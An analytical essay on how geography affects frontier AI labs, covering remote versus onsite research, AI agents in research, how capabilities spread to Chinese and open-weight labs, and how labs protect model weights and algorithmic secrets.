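Labs seem to open distant offices mainly to hire people who won't move. Constantin quotes an executive at the property company British Land, who told CNBC that the London boom was "all about talent". British Land rents out offices, so the executive has an interest in promoting the boom, but his explanation fits Google's decision to keep DeepMind in London, where its founders had built their team, after buying it in 2014.

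These cases disprove the strongest claim about distance, that only a lab in one place can reach the frontier. They don't establish how much distance hurts a lab's research, because nobody can observe how Google, for example, would have done with all its AI researchers in London. Comparing labs doesn't settle the question either. There are only a few frontier labs, and they differ in money, chips, age and leadership, any of which could hide the effect of an extra office. Success may also lead to extra offices, because a company that is already doing well can afford to open them in several cities.

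A lab with offices in two cities may have few remote teams. If a London team trains the reward model and a California team builds the data pipeline, all the members still sit with the people who review their work. The two leads need to talk to each other, but other members rarely need to talk to the other office. Studies of papers would count their joint report as the work of a single remote team.

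Individual discoveries don't settle the question either. According to a 2024 article in *Wired*, Noam Shazeer joined the project that produced the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, after overhearing colleagues discuss it in a corridor at Google. But Diederik Kingma in Amsterdam and Jimmy Ba in Toronto wrote the 2014 paper on Adam, which became one of the most widely used methods for training neural networks. Such examples also tend to come from projects that worked, because people rarely record the corridor conversations that led nowhere.

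### When AI does much of the work

The studies of onsite and remote work describe people who wrote their own code and ran their own experiments, but labs no longer work that way. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's production code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average in 2021–2025.

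AI agents could make it less valuable to work near colleagues. If three people with agents can do what used to take 15, each person has fewer colleagues to coordinate with. Agents also need written instructions and leave written logs, so a colleague in another country can read decisions that an engineer would once have explained aloud. An agent can also comment on a beginner's code without being asked, which might replace some of the feedback that the retailer's engineers lost.

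*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well AI models choose experiments, also shows how far research can proceed through written messages alone. On each of eight open-ended AI research tasks, the tested model decided what to try, and a separate coding agent wrote and ran the code and sent back a report. The coding agent was the same in every run, and the tested model never saw the code. Jaffe and Sherburn found no sign that this division made models choose worse than they did when working as a single agent. Human experts did the same tasks through the same coding agent.

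They measured skill by how much computing a model needed to match a human expert:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needs to reach a score / GPU hours the model needs to reach the same score

A model that needs 20 hours where the expert needs 40 has a multiplier of 2. Every run used a single chip and did one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2 means getting the answer in half the time. Good judgement is therefore only partly like extra hardware, because a lab can't always halve the time by doubling its chips and running more experiments at once.

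This definition also gives a reason to think closeness becomes more valuable. Once agents do the coding, a lab's progress depends on its computing power and on the people who decide how to use it. A bad choice wastes more computing power when the lab has more chips. If researchers learn good judgement by watching experienced colleagues choose, as they learn other tacit knowledge, it helps to put the few people who decide in the same room. They may also need to be near whoever allocates the computing power. A researcher in a distant office could lose an argument about chips because she was not there when it started, though no study has measured this at an AI lab.

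This argument is weak in that judgement may not stay scarce. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, several of them from frontier labs, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (confidence interval 1.15–4.37), at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But their final scores, regardless of computing used, have doubled only about every 15 months, so models are getting better at saving computing faster than at finding better answers.

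TasteVal also leaves out conceiving research, the stage that distance seems to hurt most. Jaffe and Sherburn gave each participant the problem and chose tasks with quick, checkable results, while Lin, Frey and Wu found the clearest difference between onsite and remote work at the conceiving stage. The experts in TasteVal also worked alone and could not use AI to plan experiments, so the result compares a model with a single expert, and a good team might have done better.

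Anthropic's TASTE benchmark (2026) comes closer to testing the choice of problem. Models must pick which of two proposals for AI safety experiments experienced researchers preferred, across 92 pairs. The best model tested matched the experts 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and Anthropic estimates that other researchers would match them about 77% of the time. The experts' agreement with researchers outside the panel rose from 53% to 68% after they discussed their ratings and Anthropic kept only those they felt strongly about. Discussion may have improved their judgement, but dropping the doubtful ratings would raise agreement by itself, and people can discuss proposals on a call.

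Working in the same room may help less if everyone is using their own AI assistant. Sankaran and Banerjee (2026), in *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, gave three teams of four AI researchers 100 minutes to write an empirical paper with whatever AI tools they liked, while a silent observer followed each team. The observers logged 33 uses of AI. The teams accepted one output as it was and changed five, and the observers recorded no decision about the other 27. A participant wrote that AI is "a multiplier for personal work, not team work", and members found it hard to absorb what their colleagues' assistants had produced. One team received an AI-written summary full of acronyms that nobody else understood, and another stopped using AI to design its experiment.

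As Sankaran and Banerjee acknowledge, the sprint can't separate the effect of AI from that of the time limit. It had no comparison group without AI, and a tight deadline would make any team read less carefully. The observers may also have missed decisions that people made silently. Still, the sprint suggests how an onsite team could lose its advantage. When an engineer takes her follow-up questions to her own assistant instead of a colleague, the two don't learn from each other. All three teams wanted to work through the stages together instead of in parallel, and participants asked for a way to share their AI sessions. Shared sessions would help a team spread over two cities at least as much as one in a single room.

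AI may also change the kind of work labs want to do. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models companies that choose between combining closely related ideas, which is safer, and combining distant ones, which is more profitable if it works. Under some conditions, automating a little research encourages bolder combinations, because AI makes unfamiliar fields easier to use. With more automation, rivals overtake each discovery so quickly that bold projects are no longer profitable, and companies return to small improvements. This is theory without data, but if it describes AI labs, a small loss of disruptive work from collaborating at a distance would matter less to them as automation advances.

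Agents also work through the night, when they can finish an experiment, start the next one or go badly wrong. Because London's workday starts eight hours before San Francisco's, a London office can catch a failure before the California staff wake up. The time difference mostly causes delays for human teams, but it can be a reason to have a second office when a team supervises agents.

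## How AI capabilities spread out of the clusters

If the know-how behind frontier models is tacit and passes mainly between people who work near each other, labs far from San Francisco should lag, and those with the least contact with people from the leading labs should lag most. Labs elsewhere do lag, usually by months. Whether distance is the reason depends partly on what can leave the clusters, theft aside, through papers, people, downloadable weights and the outputs of rival models.

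### Measuring the lag

For each major open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high on an index of general ability. Moonshot, a Beijing company, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. On 3 December, Kimi was still the best open-weight model and was 93 days behind. This lag grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model, so the lag at release is a better measure of how fast Moonshot caught up.

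Open-weight models' lag looks longer in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026), Barry found that GLM-5.3, made by Z.ai in Beijing, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older Chinese models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap through most of 2025 at six to ten months.

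The measured lag also depends on who sets the test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares the best American and Chinese models. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. In cybersecurity the lag was only four months, so it isn't clear that Chinese models are weakest there. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 on GPQA, a public set of graduate-level science questions (91.4% to 90.9%), but much lower on a programming test that CAISI keeps private (41.7% to 60.7%).

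*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, also found that open-weight models trailed by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the private figures are probably more accurate.

### Why open and closed don't mean China and America

Most of these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, which only roughly approximates a comparison between places. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December, 84 days further back than Kimi. Alibaba keeps its best models closed, so the open-weight ranking leaves out some of the strongest work in Hangzhou.

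Companies also choose when to release. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* on 23 October that Moonshot was already selling access to K3.1 Pro. That was 52 days after Fable 5.1 reached its score, so 12 of the 64 days came from Moonshot's decision to sell access before publishing the weights.

American labs wait longer than Chinese labs to release finished models. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Nathan Lambert argues that they often take months, partly for safety testing, while Chinese labs spend the same months improving their models. He thinks this is probably the main reason Chinese labs seem so close to American ones. If he is right, the gap between their internal models is longer than any published figure, and outsiders can't measure it.

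### Papers, code and the news that something works

Researchers in Beijing and San Francisco can read a published method on the same day. DeepSeek, for example, described a memory-saving design called MLA and a reinforcement learning method called GRPO in papers that every American lab could read. Papers therefore can't give either place much of an advantage, though labs that publish their methods give away more than labs that don't.

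Even when a lab keeps its method secret, its rivals learn that the result is possible. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon achieved after the first one did. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, built in London, predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind at first described its design only in outline, but within seven months a small academic team in Seattle had built a rival, RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and probably used about half as much computation.

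OpenAI's reasoning model o1 is a more relevant example for language models. DeepSeek matched it 130 days later with R1. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement. If so, Anthropic, which is also in San Francisco, was about nine times as fast as DeepSeek in Hangzhou, as the prediction about tacit knowledge implies. But Anthropic had more chips than DeepSeek and may already have been working on something similar. It also didn't release a reasoning model until February 2025, a month after R1.

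Even a well-informed lab can copy only so much. Epoch AI assumes a new training run takes about three months, yet Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale 52 days after Fable 5.1 reached the same score. Unless K3.1 was a short round of further training on an earlier model, Moonshot must have started training it before it could see Fable 5.1.

MiniMax and Z.ai also use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs. They could skip many of those experiments if they were able to learn what to do from papers and rumours. They presumably run some of them to test new ideas, but they must run others to relearn what people at other labs already know.

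### Researchers who change employer

Researchers who change jobs can take with them knowledge that papers leave out, such as which promising ideas failed at scale. *High stakes for nations in the great AI race* describes American companies hiring key staff from one another to learn the "secret sauce" behind a rival's model. It argues that knowledge therefore spreads slowly and at high cost in the United States, while Chinese labs publish more and also poach each other's employees.

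Meta's experience suggests that a company doesn't absorb this knowledge just by being nearby. Meta is based in Menlo Park and had one of the industry's largest stocks of chips, but its Llama 4 models disappointed in April 2025. That summer it hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and made Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, the group's chief scientist.

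Researchers kept moving between labs in 2026. In January, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz left Thinking Machines Lab, a San Francisco company they had helped found, and returned to OpenAI. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI after 22 months, according to corsummit (2026), a minor industry site. Google had paid $2.7 billion in the deal that brought him back to the company.

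All of these employers are in the Bay Area, so the moves mostly kept knowledge inside the cluster. Some people do take it elsewhere. The founders of Mistral, in Paris, came from DeepMind and Meta, and Epoch AI notes that researchers have moved there from OpenAI. But higher pay draws researchers to American labs. Junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with roughly $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for the cost of living, the American salaries are about twice as high.

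### Going home to China

A few senior people have moved from American labs to Chinese ones. Wu Yonghui left Google in early 2025 to lead research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist in December 2025. Most reports about returning researchers, though, are based on a single study of DeepSeek's staff.

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a free database of publications, to look up the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. They found institutions for 201. Of these, 111 had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions, and 49 had been at an American one at some point. Most of the 49 had spent just a year in the United States.

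Johnston and Zegart's June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution extends the study to seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known institutions, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers in China. Among authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. Johnston and Zegart conclude that American institutions are training researchers who then leave, and that China can now produce frontier researchers who never pass through the United States.

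The second conclusion is much better supported. The 70.3% can't be a return rate for Chinese researchers in general, because everyone in the sample wrote a paper for a company in China, so a Chinese student who stayed at Google wouldn't be counted. Epoch AI, which looks beyond DeepSeek, says the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay.

The underlying records also seem to mix up people with the same name. Zegart and Johnston's list of American institutions includes Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer, an early-childhood charity and ORCID, which issues identity numbers to researchers. They credit Zhenda Xie, a member of DeepSeek's core team, with eight years at UCLA and Optica, an optics society, but College Towns' *Where did the DeepSeek team study?* reports that he was educated entirely in China. *Significant errors in author information* (Augustyn,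 2026) describes a similar case, in which OpenAlex had apparently merged a paper's author with a biomedical researcher.

When an engineer in Hangzhou is merged with a namesake in Boston, the engineer falsely appears to have returned from America and is credited with the namesake's citations. Johnston and Zegart found that the 80 authors with American ties were the most cited in the sample, and such errors alone would produce that result. OpenAlex may also have missed some real years abroad, but the hospitals and drug companies suggest that false additions are the bigger problem. The true share of authors who never left China is therefore probably above 53.5%.

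The sample also includes people who aren't researchers. Of the 197 people credited on DeepSeek's V3 paper, 30 worked on data annotation and 17 on business and compliance.

A career spent in China doesn't rule out contact with American research. Microsoft has run a large lab in Beijing since 1998, and Daya Guo, one of R1's core contributors, did his doctorate jointly with it. (Zegart and Johnston's data place him at Microsoft Research in Britain.) So the study shows that a lab can get within a few months of the frontier with mostly home-trained staff, but not that those staff had learned nothing from people in the American clusters. DeepSeek now has reason to worry about knowledge leaving too. The Decoder's *US think tank warns of reverse brain drain in China's AI sector* mentions reports that some of its prominent staff had to hand over their passports.

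### Open weights

Capabilities spread fastest through open weights. Anyone with enough chips can download a model and use it the same day, without knowing how it was trained. An August 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, listed in its *Open-weight models*, found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less.

In 2026 these capabilities spread largely from China. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), open-weight models from five Chinese companies took the top five places by weekly use in July on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models. This ranking overstates their share of all AI use, because most people who use Claude don't go through OpenRouter.

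A model's weights give users its capabilities, including dangerous ones. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. But weights don't include the training data or a record of failed experiments, so a company can adapt Kimi to its own work for years without learning how to train the next version.

### Distillation

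In distillation, a lab sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The lab needs only an account, or many accounts, so one in Shanghai can do this as easily as one in San Francisco if the seller lets it buy access. Distillation can start on the day the strong model goes on sale.

Training a model on another model's outputs takes little text by the standards of AI training. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens (chunks of text a few letters long), to teach R1's reasoning to smaller models, including several of Alibaba's Qwen models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At an assumed 10,000 tokens each, that would be at least 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used.

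DeepSeek tested how well R1's abilities carried over to models trained on its outputs. The table gives the percentage of questions that R1 and three of those models answered correctly. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Model | Active weights (billions) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen, large | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
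| Distilled Qwen, medium | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, small | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Even the smallest distilled model kept most of R1's score on MATH, but it did barely better than chance on GPQA, where guessing gives 25%. Distillation seems to transfer methods for solving familiar problems better than it transfers knowledge, and a small model can't store much knowledge.

Epoch AI estimates that distillation may let a lab reach the same broad abilities with several times less computing, and considers it the most convincing explanation of how labs with few chips keep up. It acknowledges that the evidence for this estimate is patchy. It also doesn't expect distillation to be enough alone, because models learn much of their reasoning by trial and error in simulated tasks, and each lab has to build and run its own.

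How much Chinese labs rely on distillation is disputed. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 signals a new phase in the U.S.-China AI rivalry* reports that the White House and all the leading American labs have accused Chinese companies of it. Some outsiders compare the words that models overuse and conclude that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. Similar claims circulate about Anthropic's models and DeepSeek's outputs, so this evidence is weak. A better test would come if American labs stopped selling their strongest models to the public, because only labs that depend on distillation would then fall further behind.

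### Following and leading

Labs in Beijing and Hangzhou, staffed largely by people who trained in China, have repeatedly come within months of the best public American models. These short lags refute a strong version of the prediction, in which a lab must be near San Francisco to follow the frontier.

The benefit of leading is harder to judge, because a lag measures how long a follower took to do what another lab had already done. The follower starts out knowing which direction works, which the leader had to discover. Epoch AI points out that modern language models, scaling laws (which predict how performance improves with more data and computing) and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* gives an example of a follower closing a gap. In December 2024 DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 on a composite of benchmarks, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.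 By then OpenAI had already released an early version of o1, and competition had shifted to reasoning models.

This fits the evidence from scientific teams, where distance seemed to do the most harm when teams were conceiving research. It also fits a simpler explanation, that labs with the most chips can try the most ideas. MLA and GRPO show that DeepSeek can invent things, but both made a known kind of model cheaper to run or train. It would be a stronger sign if a Chinese lab started the next change of direction and the American labs needed months to follow.

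The case against clusters is also incomplete. The closest followers of the San Francisco labs are in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, where Chinese labs can learn from each other and hire each other's staff. CFR finds that the differences between Chinese labs are now much smaller than the gap between China and the United States. A Chinese cluster may be helping its labs in the same way San Francisco helps American ones. The lags show that a lab can follow from another cluster, but they barely test whether it can do so from a city with no other AI labs.

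### Chips or distance

Chinese labs are far from San Francisco and also short of chips, so either distance or the chip shortage could explain their lag. The United States restricted exports of the most powerful chips to China in October 2022. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI concludes that computing matters most in determining which companies can compete at the frontier, and doubts that copying or distillation can make up for a tenfold shortage.

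Some cases suggest that neither chips nor a good location is enough, but there are too few of them to show which matters more. xAI is in the Bay Area and has an enormous supply of chips, but Epoch AI judges that its Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. Amazon also has plenty of chips, but its best open-weight model trails Moonshot's. European companies can legally buy chips that Chinese companies can't, yet Europe produces far fewer notable models than China, partly because some European companies can't afford the chips.

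A better comparison would measure how much computing each lab needs to reach a given score at about the same date. If Chinese labs lack only chips, they should need no more computing than American labs but take longer to get it. If they lack know-how, they should waste more computing on bad runs and need more in total. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a tenth of the computing used for o1, but its o1 figure is a guess, and DeepSeek had the advantage of going second. Comparing DeepSeek with another follower, such as xAI, would be fairer, though uncertainty about Chinese chip supplies would still make the result less certain. American officials say DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips, and DeepSeek didn't disclose in its report on the model which chips it used.

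Changes over time could also separate the effects of chip access and distance. If Washington loosened its export rules and Chinese labs' lag shrank within a year, chips would be the likelier cause, since the distance would not have changed. The effect of distance could be tested with a lab that gains contact without gaining chips. MiniMax has advertised jobs in San Francisco, so if some of them are in research, its lag could be compared with those of Chinese rivals that have no office there.

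## Protecting model secrets in dense clusters and distributed teams

A lab can't stop rivals from reading its papers or buying access to its models, but it can try to protect its model weights and its algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training better or cheaper models. The location of the lab's staff matters much more for protecting the methods than for protecting the weights.

### Files and know-how

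A model's weights are stored as a large file. GPT-3's 175 billion weights, at two bytes each, take up 350 gigabytes. A lab can keep such a file on a few servers, log every access and limit how fast data leaves. Anthropic added such a limit in May 2025, when it tightened its security. Staff use the model over a network, so a researcher in London can run experiments on weights stored in Texas without having a copy.

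According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, researchers sometimes still have model weights on their laptops, though the speaker expects labs to confine the weights to data centres.

Methods are harder to confine. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, that a method can exist at once in code, in an internal document and in its developers' memories. Some methods take tens of thousands of lines of code to express, and others take a few sentences. The most valuable methods aren't always the hardest to steal. Attention, the core mechanism of the transformer, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

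Stolen weights give the thief a working model straight away. A stolen method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but it can improve several generations of models. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a lab that obtained a rival's most recent year of progress could reach the same performance with about a third of the computing.

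### What each level of protection asks of staff

A 2024 RAND report proposed five security levels for model weights. It identified 38 kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply all 38 to algorithmic secrets and add six more. One involves tampering with training data. The other five depend on who staff talk to or who can see or hear them: leaks through former employees, conversations that draw out information, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

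The table shows what the five levels mean for algorithmic secrets. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main changes for researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Standard logins and device security; any employee can still read any team's work |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and $10,000 | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it |
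| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or a malicious employee | Formal compartments, each with its own codeword and confidentiality agreement; no personal devices for research |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a year and $10 million | Remote work only from approved fixed locations; strict rules on foreign travel; two people needed to open the most sensitive material |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with several years and $1 billion | No remote work; only one compartment per person for the most sensitive work; possibly housing on site |

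Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many labs may already meet the first two levels and compare the third to normal practice at defence contractors. The top two would change how a company operates. Arranging suitable buildings and staff clearances can take years, and some measures may need government help.

The strictest protection for model weights would disrupt researchers less because it can focus on data centres. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn RAND's top security level into detailed requirements, applies to data centres and is meant to preserve productivity. A company could rebuild a data centre to meet that standard without changing where its researchers live.

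RAND's levels for algorithmic secrets rest on the judgement of 20 experts, consulted through a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Most were security specialists, and only one was listed as an expert in AI research and one in AI safety. The group was therefore well placed to judge attackers but less so to judge how much the rules would slow research. The experts disagreed most about how to weigh security against research speed, though most people on each side accepted the other side's concern.

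### One site or several

A lab with all its researchers on one site has one set of doors, networks and contractors to check. The saving is largest at the highest security levels. A level 5 building needs shielding against electronic eavesdropping, so a lab that did its most secret work in three cities would need at least three shielded buildings.

Vetting is also easier in person. The US Justice Department has prosecuted several schemes in which North Korean workers got remote technology jobs at American companies under false identities. This fraud would be much harder if the workers had to turn up every day. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that office workers can easily check a suspicious email by asking the supposed sender.

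Offices have security weaknesses too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in which hired testers tried to pick up sensitive information by looking around and succeeded in 91% of attempts.

The risks of concentration come mostly from labs being in the same city. A foreign intelligence service that wants to know what American labs are doing can put most of its people in San Francisco. Staff at rival labs there have friends in common, go to the same parties and sometimes live together. They can also leave for a rival immediately, since California doesn't enforce non-competes.

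For the company that loses the information, a knowledge spillover is a leak. The chance meetings that Atkin and colleagues linked to patent citations between Silicon Valley firms could also spread information that employers haven't published.

A lab could move to a single site away from its rivals, which would give it the security benefits of one location without the risks of sharing a city with them. But it would then struggle to hire, because experienced researchers often want to live near several possible employers.

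Opening a second research office adds devices and networks to protect, and often another country's laws to follow. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worry most about distributed work in homes, hotels, coworking spaces and conference venues, where the employer controls little. A guarded office in London is much safer than a home in San Francisco. Their level 4 allows work at several approved offices.

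Level 5 is much harder for an international lab to reach. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would limit some secrets to people cleared by a single country and would not routinely share them with foreign staff. A lab split between San Francisco and London would have to keep many of its British researchers out of its most secret American work, or give the London office its own secrets.

Colleagues who work apart also write more down, as Microsoft's staff did when they began working from home in 2020. Written discussions give a thief more to copy, but they leave a record that a security team can check, which corridor conversations usually do not.

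Another country's laws can even help protect secrets. English courts enforce reasonable non-competes, and *Business Insider* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some British staff to paid non-competes of up to a year. A researcher who waits a year brings year-old methods to her new lab. If the computing needed for a given level of performance is still halving every eight months, a rival that kept up with the field would by then need only about a third of the computing those methods require.

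Staff in a distant office may also meet fewer competitors. This advantage is shrinking in London, where OpenAI and Anthropic are both expanding. It is greatest for someone who works alone in a small town, but she is also the hardest to protect because she works from home.

### The cases that reached court

The most fully documented public case of AI trade-secret theft is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. The Wire China reports that prosecutors accused him of stealing 105 trade secrets. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages from Google's network to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. While still at Google, he founded an AI company in China and told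 investors he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

Ding was often away from his onsite job. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* reports that prosecutors said he was in China from October 2022 to March 2023. He was there again in December 2023, while another employee scanned his badge at the Google building in the United States where he worked. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024) reports that he resigned on 26 December 2023, and that three days later Google officials learned he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as a chief executive. They then searched his network history and found the uploads, which he had started making about 19 months earlier.

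Working onsite didn't protect Google in this case. Ding could have uploaded the files from anywhere with network access. The badge records should have shown that he was away, but a colleague had scanned his badge for him.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The FBI described this as the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, but the judge later threw out the espionage counts and let the theft convictions stand. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, he found that the theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and that the evidence didn't prove intentional collusion with the Chinese government. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that on 1 September Ding was sentenced to one year less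 a day in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution.

Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned his company, Shanghai Zhisuan, and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment firm that hosts programmes for entrepreneurs. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that the law behind the sanctions covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, so it doesn't require an espionage conviction.

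In the other prominent case, between two rival American labs, xAI accused a former engineer, Xuechen Li, of taking confidential material and sued him and OpenAI separately. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI on 15 June 2026, ruling that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026). She gave xAI no further chance to amend its complaint, which had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information (Law360, *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*). It is unclear whether Li worked onsite at xAI.

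The ruling shows how little protection a San Francisco lab has once an employee leaves. The lab can't use a non-compete to keep her from joining a rival, and it can't win a trade-secret case against the rival just by showing that the rival hired someone who knew the lab's methods.

Both cases began with allegations that someone took material, and computers usually log copying. A researcher who explains a training method to a friend over dinner leaves no such record. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that their experts' top concern was human intelligence, such as planting or recruiting staff, and they list former employees and unguarded conversations as separate risks. However, their example of a leak through a former employee is Ding's indictment, and he copied the files while he still worked at Google.

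Court cases can't show whether onsite or remote staff leak more. A lab could compare security incidents per employee at each office and among staff who work from home, but those counts would still miss most conversations.

### China's limits on foreign travel

China has begun to restrict foreign travel by AI researchers at private companies. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that the restrictions began at DeepSeek early in 2026 and that companies have asked senior researchers to hand over their passports. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (May 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that leading AI staff at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. Semafor compares the restrictions to existing rules for academics and nuclear scientists.

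The limits have since widened. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report from late September that some founders of well-known start-ups also need approval, as do the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. The limits are not a complete ban, and it is unclear how many families they cover.

Separate national rules that took effect on 15 September allow the government to stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology import or export rules. In The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warned that the security grounds for a ban "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted".

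DeepSeek gives away the weights of its main models, yet the Chinese government is restricting the company's staff. The government may think that the researchers' know-how is worth more than any one model, or it may mostly fear that American companies will hire them.

The limits apply at the national border, so they don't restrict movement within China. A researcher at Alibaba can have lunch with someone from DeepSeek in Hangzhou or take a job at ByteDance in Beijing. Chinese labs can therefore keep learning from one another, although their staff have fewer chances to talk to Americans. By contrast, the American labs' own security measures have to guard against competitors a few streets away as well as foreign governments.

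Semafor notes that the travel restrictions could also make it harder for Chinese labs to keep engineers when firms are already competing fiercely for them. ByteDance has offered its AI team special stock options, and a robotics company advertised an $18 million salary for a chief scientist. A Chinese researcher in California may also be less willing to go home if she thinks she couldn't leave again. The restrictions matter less to a lab like DeepSeek, which has recruited mostly in China, than to one that hopes to attract people from abroad.

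### Dividing a lab into compartments

American labs have restricted information inside their own offices. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a 2023 interview that the company tried to limit knowledge of its most valuable training methods to the people who needed it. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had adopted a practice called "tenting", in which only approved staff could know about certain projects. While OpenAI was developing its reasoning model o1, staff had to check that a colleague was approved before discussing the model in shared office space.

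Keeping an approved list for each project resembles RAND's third level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this compartmentalisation and make it the central principle of their framework, because it limits a spy who compromises one employee to only part of the lab's knowledge.

They illustrate it with an imaginary researcher, Dr Chen, who decides what data the lab should collect. Another team has found a recipe that trains models with much less computing, and she needs to know how well it works with different mixtures of data.

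With no compartments, a researcher who needs information from another team asks a colleague there, who pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, she asks her manager, who gets a summary from the other team's leader. At level 3, an authorised researcher writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the system logs the transfer. At level 4, two people must approve the transfer.

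At level 5, Dr Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. She sends her question through administrators who aren't cleared to see technical material, and two researchers in a separate secure building write a reply. A security officer reviews the reply, then staff deliver it on a storage device at an agreed handover point.

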